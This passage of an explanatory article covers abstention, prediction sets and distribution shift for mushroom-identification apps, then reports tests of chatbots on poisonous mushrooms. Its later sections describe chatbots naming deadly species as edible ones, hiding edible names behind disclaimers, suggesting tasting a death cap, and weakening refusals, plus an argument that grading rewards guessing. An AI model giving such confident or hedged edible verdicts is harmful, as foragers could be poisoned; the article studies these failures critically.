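Suppose 250 of 10,000 photographs show dangerous mushrooms. The threshold rule makes 10 deadly misses and 1,170 false alarms. The app with lists makes 2 deadly misses and 195 false alarms, but refers 1,500 photographs for review. If a deadly miss counts as a loss of 100 and discarding a safe mushroom counts as 1, the app with lists avoids a loss of 8 × 100 + 975 × 1 = 1,775, or about 1.18 per referral. Referral is therefore worthwhile if each review adds a loss of less than 1.18.

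That formula assumes a perfect expert. Singh and colleagues price mistakes separately: an expert who errs at rate ε adds ε*M* to the cost of referring a dangerous specimen and ε*F* to that of an edible one. If a share *q* of referred specimens is dangerous, the break-even price falls by

ε × [*qM* + (1 − *q*)*F*]

With *q* at 10% and an expert error rate of 1%, the price drops from 1.18 to 1.07. At an error rate of about 11%, even free reviews save nothing. The mushrooms referred to the expert are the difficult ones, so the developer should measure the expert's error rate on those rather than on mushrooms in general.

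In Singh and colleagues' benchmark of tabular records, the break-even price of a referral rose from 0.82 to 4.35 false alarms as the cost of missing a rare case rose from 5 to 50. Referral still saved money as long as the expert was wrong less than 18% of the time. How much it saved is uncertain, because the paper gives the threshold rule's average cost as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another.

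Experts can also fall behind. If an app refers 150 photographs a day and its experts can check only 120, the backlog grows by 30 a day, and foragers won't wait a week to learn whether their mushrooms are safe to eat.

### Lists that always contain something poisonous

Under the no-dangerous-species rule, the app may almost never call a mushroom edible. If each of 49 dangerous species appeared on the lists of just 2% of edible mushrooms, independently of the others, only 37% of edible mushrooms would get a list with none of them, and at 5% each, only 8% would. In practice, several dangerous species tend to appear on the lists for the same difficult photographs, so the app would clear more edible mushrooms than this, but long lists are still a serious problem.

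Bi and colleagues' study used records from 3,434 people, of whom 83% had Parkinson's disease, 12% were healthy and 5% had a rarer, atypical condition. For the typical participant, about three-quarters of the entries were blank. When the model had to give one diagnosis, it recognised only 10% of the atypical cases. Its lists of possible diagnoses included the right one for 98% of these cases, and lists combined from 21 analyses included it for all of them.

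But the atypical condition was on 97.5% of all the combined lists. If it were a deadly mushroom, an app using those lists could label at most 2.5% of photographs "edible". Perfect coverage was of little use here because the warning hardly distinguished one patient from another.

Another version, which added a diagnosis when the estimated costs favoured it, included the atypical condition on 77% of all lists and on 97% of the lists for people who had it. Building the lists better can therefore remove the warning from some of them, but most still carried it because so much information was missing. The same limit applies to a mushroom app working from poor photographs.

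### Lists compared with a plain cost threshold

The no-dangerous-species rule allows the answer "edible" only when the list isn't empty and each dangerous species falls below its own cutoff. The cost rule compares the total probability of the dangerous species with *c*/*M*. The table applies both rules to four photographs, using the list cutoffs above and *c*/*M* = 0.5%.

| Network's probabilities | List | List rule | Cost rule |
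|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom 99%, destroying angel 1% | Both | Abstain | Abstain |
| Twelve edible species 8% each, twenty dangerous species 0.2% each | Empty | Abstain | Abstain |
| Field mushroom 96%, twenty dangerous species 0.2% each | Field mushroom | "Edible" | Abstain |
| Field mushroom 99.6%, destroying angel 0.4% | Both | Abstain | "Edible" |

In the third row, the list rule clears a mushroom with a 4% danger probability because no single species reaches its cutoff. In the fourth, the cost rule clears a mushroom that the list rule would stop. If the probabilities are accurate, the cost rule is right in both rows. If the network routinely gives destroying angels probabilities that are too low, the list rule is safer, because its cutoff is set using real destroying angels.

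An app that shows only a verdict, and whose probabilities have passed a check near the threshold, gains little from listing candidate species. The cost rule is simpler, adapts to each user's losses and doesn't need a calibration sample for every species. Lists help when the developer has enough specimens of the main deadly species to set a separate error limit for each, or when somebody will use the names on the list. A mycologist can check two candidates faster than 1,604, and the app can ask for a photograph of the feature that separates them.

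An app can also combine the two rules, saying "edible" only when the list contains no dangerous species and the danger probability is below the cost threshold. The extra condition can only remove "edible" answers, so the cap on deadly misses still holds for each species, but the app answers less often.

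## When the species, place, season or camera changes

The guarantees in the previous sections depend on the calibration set resembling the mushrooms that people photograph later. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to test a system and the cases it handles in use, and its effect depends on what has changed. Dangerous mushrooms may become more common but look the same. Familiar species may look different because of a new camera, wet weather or the age of the specimen. A mushroom may also belong to an *unknown species*, one absent from the training data.

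### When dangerous mushrooms become more common

Suppose an app has a deadly-miss rate of 1% and labels 60% of edible specimens edible. The table shows how the results for 100,000 photographs change when the share of dangerous mushrooms rises from 1% to 20%, perhaps after heavy rain.

| Share dangerous | Dangerous mushrooms called "edible" | Edible mushrooms called "edible" | "Edible" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
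| 1% | 10 | 59,400 | Once in about 5,900 |
| 20% | 200 | 48,000 | Once in 241 |

The deadly-miss rate is 1% in both rows, so a certificate for it still holds, because the rate depends only on dangerous specimens and those look the same as before. But someone who reads "edible" now faces about 25 times the risk they did before.

Marginal coverage has no such protection, because it averages over all photographs. The lists in the earlier example, which never included the true name of a deadly mushroom, met a 95% target when 1% of mushrooms were deadly. If 20% were deadly, coverage would fall to 77%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same failure by resampling a medical test set to change how often each diagnosis occurs. Coverage met its target on the original test set but not on the resampled one.

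A pooled certificate can fail too if the mix of dangerous species changes. The app in the earlier example missed 49% of fool's funnels but still met a 1% cap, because they made up only 2% of dangerous specimens. If that share rose to 10%, its pooled deadly-miss rate would be 4.9%.

The network's probabilities also become wrong, because they reflect how common each species was in the old data. *Label-shift correction* multiplies each species' probability by a ratio,

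(new share of the species) / (old share of the species)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. It works if the original probabilities were calibrated and each species still looks the way it did.

For the app in the table, the ratio is 20 for dangerous mushrooms and 80/99, or about 0.81, for edible ones. The correction raises a photograph's danger probability from 0.4% to 9%. With a cutoff of 0.5%, the app would have labeled this mushroom edible before the correction, but now it should abstain. If the developer leaves the probabilities uncorrected, the cutoff has to fall from 0.5% to about 0.02%.

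The developer can use the same ratios to weight the calibration photographs when building prediction sets. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends weighting or resampling when the new frequencies are known in advance, for example from a hospital's records of past years, but nobody keeps comparable records of the mushrooms that foragers photograph.

It is possible to estimate the new share of dangerous mushrooms without labels, if the app's error rates haven't changed. The app above withholds the answer "edible" from 99% of dangerous specimens and 40% of edible ones. If it withholds that answer from a share *f* of all photographs, the dangerous share is

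(*f* − 0.40) / (0.99 − 0.40)

By this formula, a rise in *f* from 40.6% to 51.8% means that the dangerous share has gone from 1% to 20%. But a smudged lens could also raise *f*. If it made the app withhold "edible" from 50% of edible mushrooms, the formula would give a dangerous share of 18% when the true share was still 1%. That mistake would only make the app too cautious. If photographs of edible mushrooms became clearer, however, the formula could miss a real increase in the dangerous share.

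Sometimes the mix of regions or habitats changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports an experiment in which 26 groups of images, each containing three classes, were mixed in different random proportions to create 100 test environments. With a 95% target, standard conformal prediction fell short in a significant number of them. A method that adapts to the mix reached the target in most, without being given each image's group. A mushroom app using this method would need every region represented in its calibration set.

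### What a split by year measures

Researchers usually shuffle their photographs before dividing them into training and test sets, which hides changes over time. Picek and colleagues avoided this in the FungiTastic collection by putting observations up to the end of 2021 in the training set, those from 2022 in the validation set and those from 2023 in the test set. In a smaller version covering six genera, the training set has 215 species, of which 196 appear in the 2022 data and 193 in the 2023 data. The frequencies of the species also change between the sets.

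In a test restricted to species seen in training, the best of eight networks named 70.2% of the 2023 photographs correctly. It scored only 39.8% on macro F1, which combines missed and mistaken identifications and gives every species equal weight. The test is realistic for an app released one year and used the next. It doesn't measure how much the passage of time lowered the scores, because there are no results from a shuffled split to compare them with, and rare species would be hard to recognise in any year.

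Extra information about a find can make an app more sensitive to changes in place and season. When Picek and colleagues gave a network the habitat, the month and the material the mushroom grew on, accuracy on the six genera rose by 3.6 percentage points. Nearly all the observations come from Denmark, so the network may have partly learned when and where each species grows there. The Californian poisonings described earlier happened between November and March. A network that had learned to associate death caps with a Danish autumn could give them too low a probability in January.

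The FungiCLEF 2024 test included photographs from a second country, but too few to settle how a change of country affects results. Picek and colleagues took 215 of its 22,412 observations from a Czech app, mainly as a check against cheating, and published no separate scores for them.

### When familiar species look different

A change in appearance can invalidate even a certificate for a single species. Suppose an app misses 8% of young death caps and 0.2% of mature ones. If a tenth of the certified sample was young, the overall miss rate is 0.98%, within a 1% limit. Early in the season, when perhaps 60% of the death caps are young, the same app's miss rate rises to 4.9% because the sample no longer resembles what people are picking.

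Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how such changes affect prediction sets. They calibrated six networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target, then tested them on altered images without changing the thresholds. The table shows coverage under the standard method for an older convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a newer design, ViT-B, at the mildest and strongest of five levels of alteration.

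| Alteration | ResNet-50, mildest | ResNet-50, strongest | ViT-B, mildest | ViT-B, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 87.1% | 75.6% | 87.7% | 82.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.9% | 24.5% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| Contrast | 80.8% | 7.3% | 85.3% | 28.0% |

The mildest motion blur raised the share of lists that ResNet-50 got wrong from 10% to 19%. Foragers often take handheld photos under trees, so this kind of blur is common in the photos a mushroom app receives.

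Coverage fell even when nobody had altered the images. ImageNet-V2 is a later collection whose creators followed the original collection process as closely as they could, yet the standard method covered only 80% to 82% of its photographs across all six networks. On drawings, cartoons and other renderings of the same classes, coverage was 50% for ResNet-50 and 58% for ViT-B. Larger and more accurate networks generally lost less coverage, but using them did not restore the guarantee.

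The choice of score also matters. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested 17 networks trained on very large image collections. Adaptive prediction sets, which add names until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold, met or nearly met the 90% coverage target on shifted versions of ImageNet. The standard method and a variant that penalises long lists often fell well short.

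Adaptive sets kept their coverage by getting longer. With CLIP, a network used without further training, they averaged 19.2 names on the shifted images, compared with 7.7 for the standard method. A mushroom app that abstains whenever a dangerous species is on the list would then abstain much more often. For poor photographs, this is safer than giving short lists that omit the right name. But coverage of the worst class still fell, so the longer lists would not protect users from every deadly species. Adaptive sets also don't always keep their coverage. In Kasa and Taylor's tests with ResNet-50, they covered only 71% of the renderings.

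Good results before a shift don't show which systems will fail after it. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied tables of records affected by the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage on validation data from before the shift ranged from 83.6% to 99.9%, with most results near the 90% target. Coverage on later data ranged from 12% to 100%.

### Weighting the calibration photographs

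*Weighted conformal prediction* can restore coverage if the developer knows exactly how the photographs have changed. Each calibration photograph *x* gets a weight equal to the *likelihood ratio*:

*w*(*x*) = (probability of such a photograph in use) / (its probability in the calibration data)

A weight of 5 means that photographs like this one are five times as common in use as in the calibration data. The threshold becomes the lowest score for which the photographs scoring at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. That total includes the new photograph's own weight, placed at the highest possible score. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

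Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration photographs are well lit and 100 are dim, and the lists contain the right name for 98% of the well-lit ones and 68% of the dim ones. Average coverage is 95%. If half the photographs in use are dim, coverage falls to 83%. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a dim photograph and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a well-lit one, so weighting the calibration photographs by these ratios gives the two groups equal influence. The threshold is then loosened until the weighted average coverage returns to 95%.

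Weighting the photographs makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on 100 of the 1,000. A common measure of effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 360, so the 1,000 weighted photographs give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

The ratio is easy to calculate when lighting has only two levels, but a real photograph has millions of pixel values, and nobody knows the probability of a particular image. According to *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, the original work by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019 covers the case where the information needed for these weights is known. In practice, a developer can train a second classifier to distinguish old photographs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a photograph a probability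 *q* of being new, the estimated ratio is *q*/(1 − *q*). Errors in the estimated ratios affect the coverage, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

Weighting also needs some overlap between the old and new conditions. If the calibration set contains no flash photographs, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

Weighted conformal prediction assumes *covariate shift*, in which the mix of photographs changes but the probability of each species, given the photograph, does not. For mushrooms, this assumption is the most serious problem, because a photograph that almost certainly shows an edible white mushroom in one country may show a deadly lookalike in another. Many of the people poisoned in California had picked similar mushrooms abroad, so a mushroom app would encounter this kind of change, and weighting photographs by how common they are would not correct for it.

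*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows both the photographs and the labels to change. The developer first specifies a family of possible likelihood ratios, and the method aims for the target coverage under every shift in that family whose ratios stay below a fixed limit. A developer might prepare for any mix of young and mature specimens in bright and dim light. The specimens would then need labels for age as well as species, and the guarantee doesn't extend to changes the developer didn't anticipate.

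### Abstaining under changed conditions

Abstention should help when photographs become harder, if the network's confidence falls when it starts making mistakes. The likelihood-ratio scores in *Know When to Abstain* use information beyond the network's probabilities. One compares the network's internal features for a photograph with those for training images it classified correctly and those it got wrong. This score is higher when the photograph is closer to the correctly classified images. The best version for a conventionally trained network also uses the gap between the two highest raw class scores.

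In the paper, Heng and Soh tested these scores on ImageNet photographs mixed with altered or unusual ones, and summarised each result as the average selective risk over all answer rates. They obtained the following figures for one accurate network.

| Test images | Top probability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet plus sketches | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet plus corrupted images | 6.4% | 5.1% |

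The combined score was better in every row, but its average selective risk with sketches was still higher than the ordinary top probability's without them. The better score therefore did not fully offset the effect of the change in images. On shifted product reviews, the best of the new scores lowered average selective risk only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

These results measure how well each score ranks cases from most to least reliable. They don't show what happens to a threshold that a developer set before the shift. A mushroom app that keeps its old threshold could exceed the cap on its deadly-miss rate even if the ranking remained good. The experiments also count all errors equally.

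The simplest of these scores is the gap between the two highest raw scores, which needs no extra data. A developer could try it on an existing network in an afternoon, then compare the deadly-miss rates on photographs from a different region.

### Species missing from the training data

None of the guarantees described so far hold for an unknown species. A prediction set can contain only species on the app's list, so its coverage for an unknown species is zero. If 30% of photographs show unknown species and the prediction sets cover 95% of the rest, overall coverage is 66.5%. The deadly-miss certificate does not apply to a poisonous species that was not in its sample.

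The FungiCLEF 2024 test included 649 unknown species, 46% of its total. They would make up a smaller share of the specimens a forager sees, because species new to a long-running collection tend to be rare.

The usual remedy is to reject photographs that seem unfamiliar. Developers can measure unfamiliarity in several ways:

- *Top probability:* reject the photograph if no species has a high enough probability.
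- *Highest raw score:* do the same with the network's scores before it turns them into probabilities.
- *Entropy:* reject the photograph if the probability is spread over too many species.
- *Distance:* reject the photograph if its internal features lie far from the average features of every known species.

Converting raw scores to probabilities discards information. With two species, scores of 12 and 6 give the same probabilities as scores of 6 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. But the lower pair may mean that the photograph shows few of the features the network uses to recognize either species.

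For FungiTastic, Picek and colleagues tested three of these measures with two networks: BEiT, which was trained on fungi, and DINOv2, a general image network to which they added one trained layer. The first figure in each cell is the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unknown specimen as more unfamiliar than a random known one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. The second figure is the share of one group, known or unknown, that the detector gets right when it is set to get 95% of the other group right.

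| Measure | BEiT | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 79.8%; 25.3% | 82.4%; 32.5% |
| Highest raw score | 83.9%; 27.7% | 74.5%; 36.9% |
| Distance to nearest species average | 73.9%; 23.2% | 69.2%; 12.1% |

The second figure usually means the share of unknown specimens that the detector rejects while accepting 95% of known ones. If it does here, even the best detector accepts 63% of unknown specimens. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Using the highest raw score gives the best AUC with BEiT, but with DINOv2 it catches the most unknown specimens at the strict setting.

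### Why lookalikes get through

Etheredge points out that an unseen fungus is less obviously out of place than a photograph of a dog, because it has much in common with the known fungi. If an unknown deadly species resembles the field mushroom, the network extracts similar features from both. It may then give "field mushroom" a high probability with low entropy, and the features will lie close to the field mushroom's average. All the measures fail together because they depend on the same features.

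The limit applies to any detector. If photographs of the two species are statistically identical, a rule that rejects 95% of the unknown species must also reject 95% of field mushrooms. More generally, the rejection rates for two species can differ by no more than the *total variation distance* between their photographs, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. If that distance is 0.2 and the app rejects 5% of field mushrooms, it can reject at most 25% of the unknown species. Only another kind of evidence, such as a picture of the stem base or a spore print, can raise the limit.

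### Training on examples of the unknown

A network rejects unknown species better after training on examples of species outside its list. In *Entropy-guided Open-set Fine-grained Fungi Recognition*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe the system that won the 2023 FungiCLEF contest. They first looked for a threshold on the highest raw score, but found no clear boundary between known and unknown specimens in the test data. They then used photographs of unknown species from the validation set to train the network to spread its probability evenly over all the known species, so that unfamiliar mushrooms would produce high entropy.

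With the same training data, replacing the raw score with entropy cut wrong answers from 33.8% to 21.0%. It also raised the poisonous-confusion loss from 0.190 to 0.254, because the program labelled more specimens "unknown" and the contest counted that label as edible. The higher loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous advice. Ren and colleagues later lowered the loss by adding a training penalty for confusing poisonous species with edible ones.

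Etheredge's results for the 2024 contest show that a threshold can do little without such training. With no rejection, 37.9% of answers were wrong. The entropy threshold that had worked best on Etheredge's own validation data reduced this only to 37.7% on the public test. The separate detector described earlier reduced it to 24.6%.

That detector is a small network that uses the main network's internal features to classify the species as known or unknown. Its training data were real photographs of known and unknown species and artificial features that a third network generated. Most of the improvement came from the real examples. In one comparison on a single network, 38.6% of answers were wrong without a detector, 37.2% with one trained on about 2,000 samples of unknown species, and 29.1% with one trained on about 19,000.

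The unknown species used for training came from the same Danish source as nearly all of the test data, so they may prepare the network poorly for a Californian or Chinese species. A developer could run a harsher test by removing entire dangerous species from the training data, retraining the network and counting how many of them the app would ever call edible. Even if it called none of 49 removed species edible, the 95% upper bound on the share of such species it would call edible would be 5.9%. The bound also assumes that the next unknown species resembles a random draw from those 49, which nobody can check in advance.

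Other researchers have tried to reject misclassified photographs and unknown species with a single score. *Know When to Abstain* cites work by Xia and Bouganis and by Narasimhan and colleagues that models the two problems separately and then combines them. Heng and Soh simplify this by putting every wrong answer in one group, whether the species is unknown or the network has confused two known ones.

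A single group suits a forager, who can be poisoned either way. In Heng and Soh's main tests, Xia and Bouganis's score did worse than the ordinary top probability, with an average selective risk of 5.9% compared with 5.4% on the same accurate network as before. Those tests changed the appearance of known classes, but the score was designed mainly for unknown classes, so they don't fairly test its intended use. Heng and Soh report that their own scores also did best on images of unknown classes.

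### Using labels from the new conditions

A small set of labelled specimens from the new place or season can help more than any adjustment based on photographs alone. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use these specimens without retraining the original network. Some are used to train an *audit model*, which predicts whether the original network will be right about a photograph, and the rest are used to set the conformal threshold.

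In a two-class problem, the audit model's estimate can replace the network's probabilities. Suppose the network classifies a specimen as edible and the audit model estimates a 90% chance that this is right. The new probabilities are then 90% for edible and 10% for dangerous, whatever probabilities the network originally gave. The audit model can be simple, because predicting where the network fails is easier than learning every species again.

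Another version groups photographs by the audit model's estimate and sets thresholds so that each group reaches the target coverage. If the audit model puts some photographs in the wrong group, the guarantee for the true groups weakens by

(1 + α) × (share of photographs in the wrong group) / (size of the group)

If the target is 95%, a group contains 20% of all photographs, and 2% of all photographs are put in the wrong group, the guarantee for that group falls to 84.5%. These mistakes most affect small groups of difficult photographs.

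The method assumes nothing about how the new conditions differ from the old ones, but it does assume that the labelled specimens are exchangeable with those people will photograph next. A Californian sample from one wet winter may not represent the dry winter that follows. The basic guarantee is also marginal, so a developer who wants to certify a 1% deadly-miss rate in California still needs at least 299 dangerous Californian specimens.

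*Adaptive conformal inference*, a method by the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, goes further and does without exchangeability. It adjusts the miss rate that it aims for, *a*, after every case:

new *a* = old *a* + γ × (α − *e*)

Here α is the target, γ is the size of the adjustments, and *e* is 1 if the last list omitted the true species and 0 otherwise. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers *a* by 0.95 percentage points and makes the next list longer. A success raises *a* by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when there are 19 successes for each miss. Over 10,000 photographs, the share of misses stays within about one percentage point of 5%, however the mushrooms or cameras change.

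The app can calculate *e* only if it receives the true species soon after each answer, which rarely happens in foraging. People who throw a mushroom away, or eat it and stay well, don't find out what species it was. Someone who falls ill hours later contacts a hospital, not the app's developer. Experts do check finds posted on recording sites, but the people who post them may take better photos than a forager deciding what to cook, and of different mushrooms.

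FungiTastic includes a benchmark for methods that adapt over time, in which a program can use all observations made before the current one. This is a reasonable test for a recording site with a steady supply of expert labels, but an app for foragers would have far fewer such labels to learn from.

Adaptive conformal inference would be unsuitable for deadly mushrooms even if labels arrived promptly. It becomes more cautious only after a miss, and when the miss is a death cap called edible, someone may already have eaten it. Its guarantee covers the long-run average, so it can still hold when misses cluster after heavy rain, provided enough successes follow. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* also found that the method restored marginal coverage under severe shift but made the prediction sets much less informative.

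### Margins, regions and refusals

No method can cap the deadly-miss rate under every possible change unless it never labels anything edible. Suppose an app labels only one kind of photograph edible. In a new place, a deadly species could produce photographs of that kind, and the app would miss every specimen. Unlabelled photographs from the new place can't rule this out, because they would look the same whichever species they showed. Any useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption about what stays the same or a limit on how much can change.

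If no kind of photograph becomes more than *B* times as common among photographs of dangerous mushrooms, the deadly-miss rate can rise at most *B*-fold. In the death cap example, the share of young specimens went from 10% to 60%, so *B* is 6. To stay below 1% after such a change, the developer has to leave a safety margin by certifying a rate of 1/6%, or about 0.17%, beforehand. At 95% confidence, that takes 1,796 dangerous specimens with no misses, instead of the 299 needed to certify 1%.

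The danger threshold needs its own margin, because the share of dangerous mushrooms can change even when their appearance doesn't. A developer who thinks that share could reach 20% can use the corrected cutoff of 0.02% all year. The app will answer less often in ordinary weeks, but it won't depend on someone noticing a dangerous season in time.

Calibrating by region lets the developer replace part of the margin with evidence. The developer collects specimens and certifies the classifier separately for each region and season, including the young, wet and badly lit specimens that people actually photograph. Four regions with two seasons each would take at least 2,392 dangerous specimens for a 1% cap, or more if the developer wants 95% confidence in all eight certificates together. Where specimens are scarce, the developer should certify fewer places.

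The app can refuse to call anything edible outside the regions and months it was tested for. A phone can usually supply its location and the date, so this rule doesn't depend on the network detecting that a photograph is unfamiliar. If the user has turned off location or uploads an old picture, the app should treat the place as unknown and abstain.

Restricting a classifier to a declared region does not rule out species there that are unknown to it. The developer can reduce that risk by allowing the answer "edible" for only a few species, chosen with local mycologists. Every known dangerous lookalike of those species in the region must be in both the training data and the certified sample. Under this rule, the app may never answer "edible" for a white mushroom in a Californian meadow.

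## How often chatbots hold back when shown a poisonous mushroom

A forager can send the photograph to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini instead of using an identification app. Chatbots run on language models, networks trained to continue text, and many now accept pictures. Chatbots have no set danger threshold based on the costs of a deadly miss and a false alarm. Whether a chatbot names the mushroom, adds a warning or declines depends on its training and on what the user asks.

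In September 2026 Quesma published two tests of how often chatbots hold back when shown a poisonous mushroom. One required them to reply with species names alone, and the other let them reply as in an ordinary chat.

### When the model has to give a name

For the forced test, Quesma used 1,040 FungiTastic photographs of 36 edible and 19 poisonous species, usually 20 per species. The models had to return the five most likely Latin names and nothing else. The company published its code, the list of photographs and every answer.

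The most accurate models in the original run, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, misidentified about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms as edible species. The rate was 28% for Grok 4.6, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz, and over a third for Qwen3.8 27B. All of these rates are far above a 1% cap.

The models did worse on some species than the average suggests. They identified the fatal dapperling (*Lepiota subincarnata*) correctly only 5% of the time and mistook it for an edible species 32% of the time. They mistook death caps for edible species 17% of the time, often for the grisette, and the deadly splendid webcap 27% of the time, for species such as the chanterelle. Telling the models that the photograph came from Denmark did not help, although Wolf and colleagues' network had improved a good deal when given the date, country and habitat.

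Muse Spark 1.2 had a low rate of dangerous errors, but Quesma says it looks safe only because it so often declined to guess. Declining to identify a death cap does prevent a deadly error, so the model deserves some credit, but how much depends on which photographs it declined. A model that declined half of all photographs at random would make half as many deadly errors, but it would also give half as many useful answers and be no better at recognising danger.

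Quesma later added newer models and found that the first name Gemini 3.8 Flash gave was right for 65% of all the photographs, and that its five names included the right one for 85%. These lists resemble prediction sets, but they always have five names, however clear the photograph is, and have no coverage guarantee. A developer could still apply the earlier rule and withhold "edible" whenever a dangerous species is on the list. If coverage were also 85% for photographs of poisonous species, at most 15% of those photographs could still be labelled "edible" under that rule.

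### When the model can answer freely

In the free-answer test, Quesma showed nine models 360 photographs of the 19 poisonous species and asked what the mushroom was. The table shows how often each model named the species correctly and how often its reply included a request for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside, a spore print or details of the habitat.

| Model | Correct species | Asked for evidence when right | Asked for evidence when wrong |
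|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% |

Quesma compares GPT-6 Astra's 32% with its 54% in the forced test, but the 54% covers all 55 species and the 32% only the poisonous ones, so the drop may partly reflect harder photographs. The forced-test figures Quesma uses for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are lower than those models' scores on all species, which suggests that these figures cover only poisonous species. Both models' scores dropped by eight percentage points.

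Every model asked for evidence more often when it was wrong, so a request signals a higher risk of error. Suppose an app treated every request as an abstention and accepted all other answers. An answer counts as wrong unless it gives the correct species name. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the app would answer about 182 of the 360 photographs and get about 25 wrong. With GPT-6 Astra, it would answer only about 14 and get none wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash would do better than Astra, with about 51 answers and no errors.

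Asking for more evidence helps only if the model then uses it well. Vesti.bg's *ChatGPT почти уби жена, след като ѝ даде съвет за отровно растение* relays a woman's account of a friend who sent ChatGPT photographs of a garden plant. ChatGPT identified it as carrot leaves and called poison hemlock very unlikely. It gave the same answer after the friend sent more pictures, although the woman thought they clearly showed hemlock's purple-spotted stems. Google Lens identified the plant as hemlock, and so did ChatGPT when given the same pictures in a separate session.

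Across nine models and 3,240 answers, the free-answer test produced only one dangerous error with no warning, when Gemini 3.8 Flash called a brown roll-rim a shiitake. Quesma also singles out two answers from Claude Fable 5.1 about the chestnut dapperling and two from Claude Sonnet 5 about the disputed yellow knight, all of which included some caution. This is a much better record than the forced test would suggest. Quesma found the models' guesses no more accurate than in the forced test, so the improvement came from the warnings.

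### Why a disclaimer is not an abstention

A chatbot that adds a disclaimer still gives a verdict or a name, whereas one that abstains withholds the verdict. Quesma's sample answers for one photograph of fool's funnels include examples of both.

| Answer, in summary | Type of output | Name the user is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot identify it with confidence; several groups look similar, some of them deadly | Abstention | No single name |
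| Most resembles fool's funnel; treat as poisonous | "Dangerous" | A deadly species |
| Most resembles a snowy waxcap; do not eat it on the basis of this identification | Edible name with a disclaimer | An edible species |

All three discourage eating the mushroom, but only the last also gives the user a reason to eat it, because snowy waxcaps are edible. The disclaimer is as safe as the abstention only if it leads no more people to eat the mushroom than the abstention does.

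A warning also carries little information if it comes with nearly every answer. Suppose 5% of the mushrooms people photograph are dangerous, and a chatbot warns against eating 99.9% of the dangerous ones and 99% of the edible ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after a warning is

(0.05 × 0.999) / (0.05 × 0.999 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 5.04%

The user has learned almost nothing about this particular mushroom. The app in the earlier example withheld the answer "edible" from 99% of dangerous mushrooms and 40% of edible ones. When that app holds back, the chance that the mushroom is dangerous rises from 5% to 11.5%. We can't tell from the free-answer test which of these cases the chatbots resemble, because it included no edible mushrooms.

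Whether a chatbot looks safe can therefore depend on how testers classify disclaimers. If they excuse an edible name that comes with any warning, Gemini 3.8 Flash made one deadly miss in 360, or 0.3%, with a 95% upper bound of 1.3%, slightly too high to certify a 1% cap. If they count every edible name as a deadly miss, even those with a warning, the rate will be higher. The stricter count is closer to the definition used for apps, because the model has still presented a poisonous mushroom as an edible species.

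Requests for evidence raise the same problem. A reply that says only "Send a picture of the stem base" abstains for now, but "Probably a brittlegill; send a picture of the stem base" already gives the user a name. Quesma printed nine answers about a death cap photographed from above, and eight of them suggested a brittlegill (*Russula*), a genus with many edible species. Only one of those eight mentioned the death cap. Two suggested tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out, a common test for brittlegills that makes sense only if the mushroom is one.

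A chatbot can refuse and then weaken its refusal later in the same reply. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, a 2026 paper on training such models, gives an example in which a user posts a photograph of mushrooms and asks how to cook them. One version of a model declines because it cannot identify the species, but then adds that the user can cook them in many ways if sure they are edible, which the user's question had already assumed.

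Comparing several chatbots doesn't reliably remove these errors either. In an informal Polish test described by Centrum.cz, four chatbots agreed on only one of six mushrooms, and such disagreement is a useful sign of doubt. But for the brown roll-rim that Gemini 3.8 Flash called a shiitake, all eight answers Quesma printed listed an edible species first, and in five it was shiitake. Someone who checked a second chatbot would probably have felt reassured.

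### How grading rewards guessing

The usual way of scoring language models gives developers little reason to make them abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students facing hard exam questions. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average, which is never worse than abstaining. Developers select and tune models on such scores, so the scoring favours models that guess.

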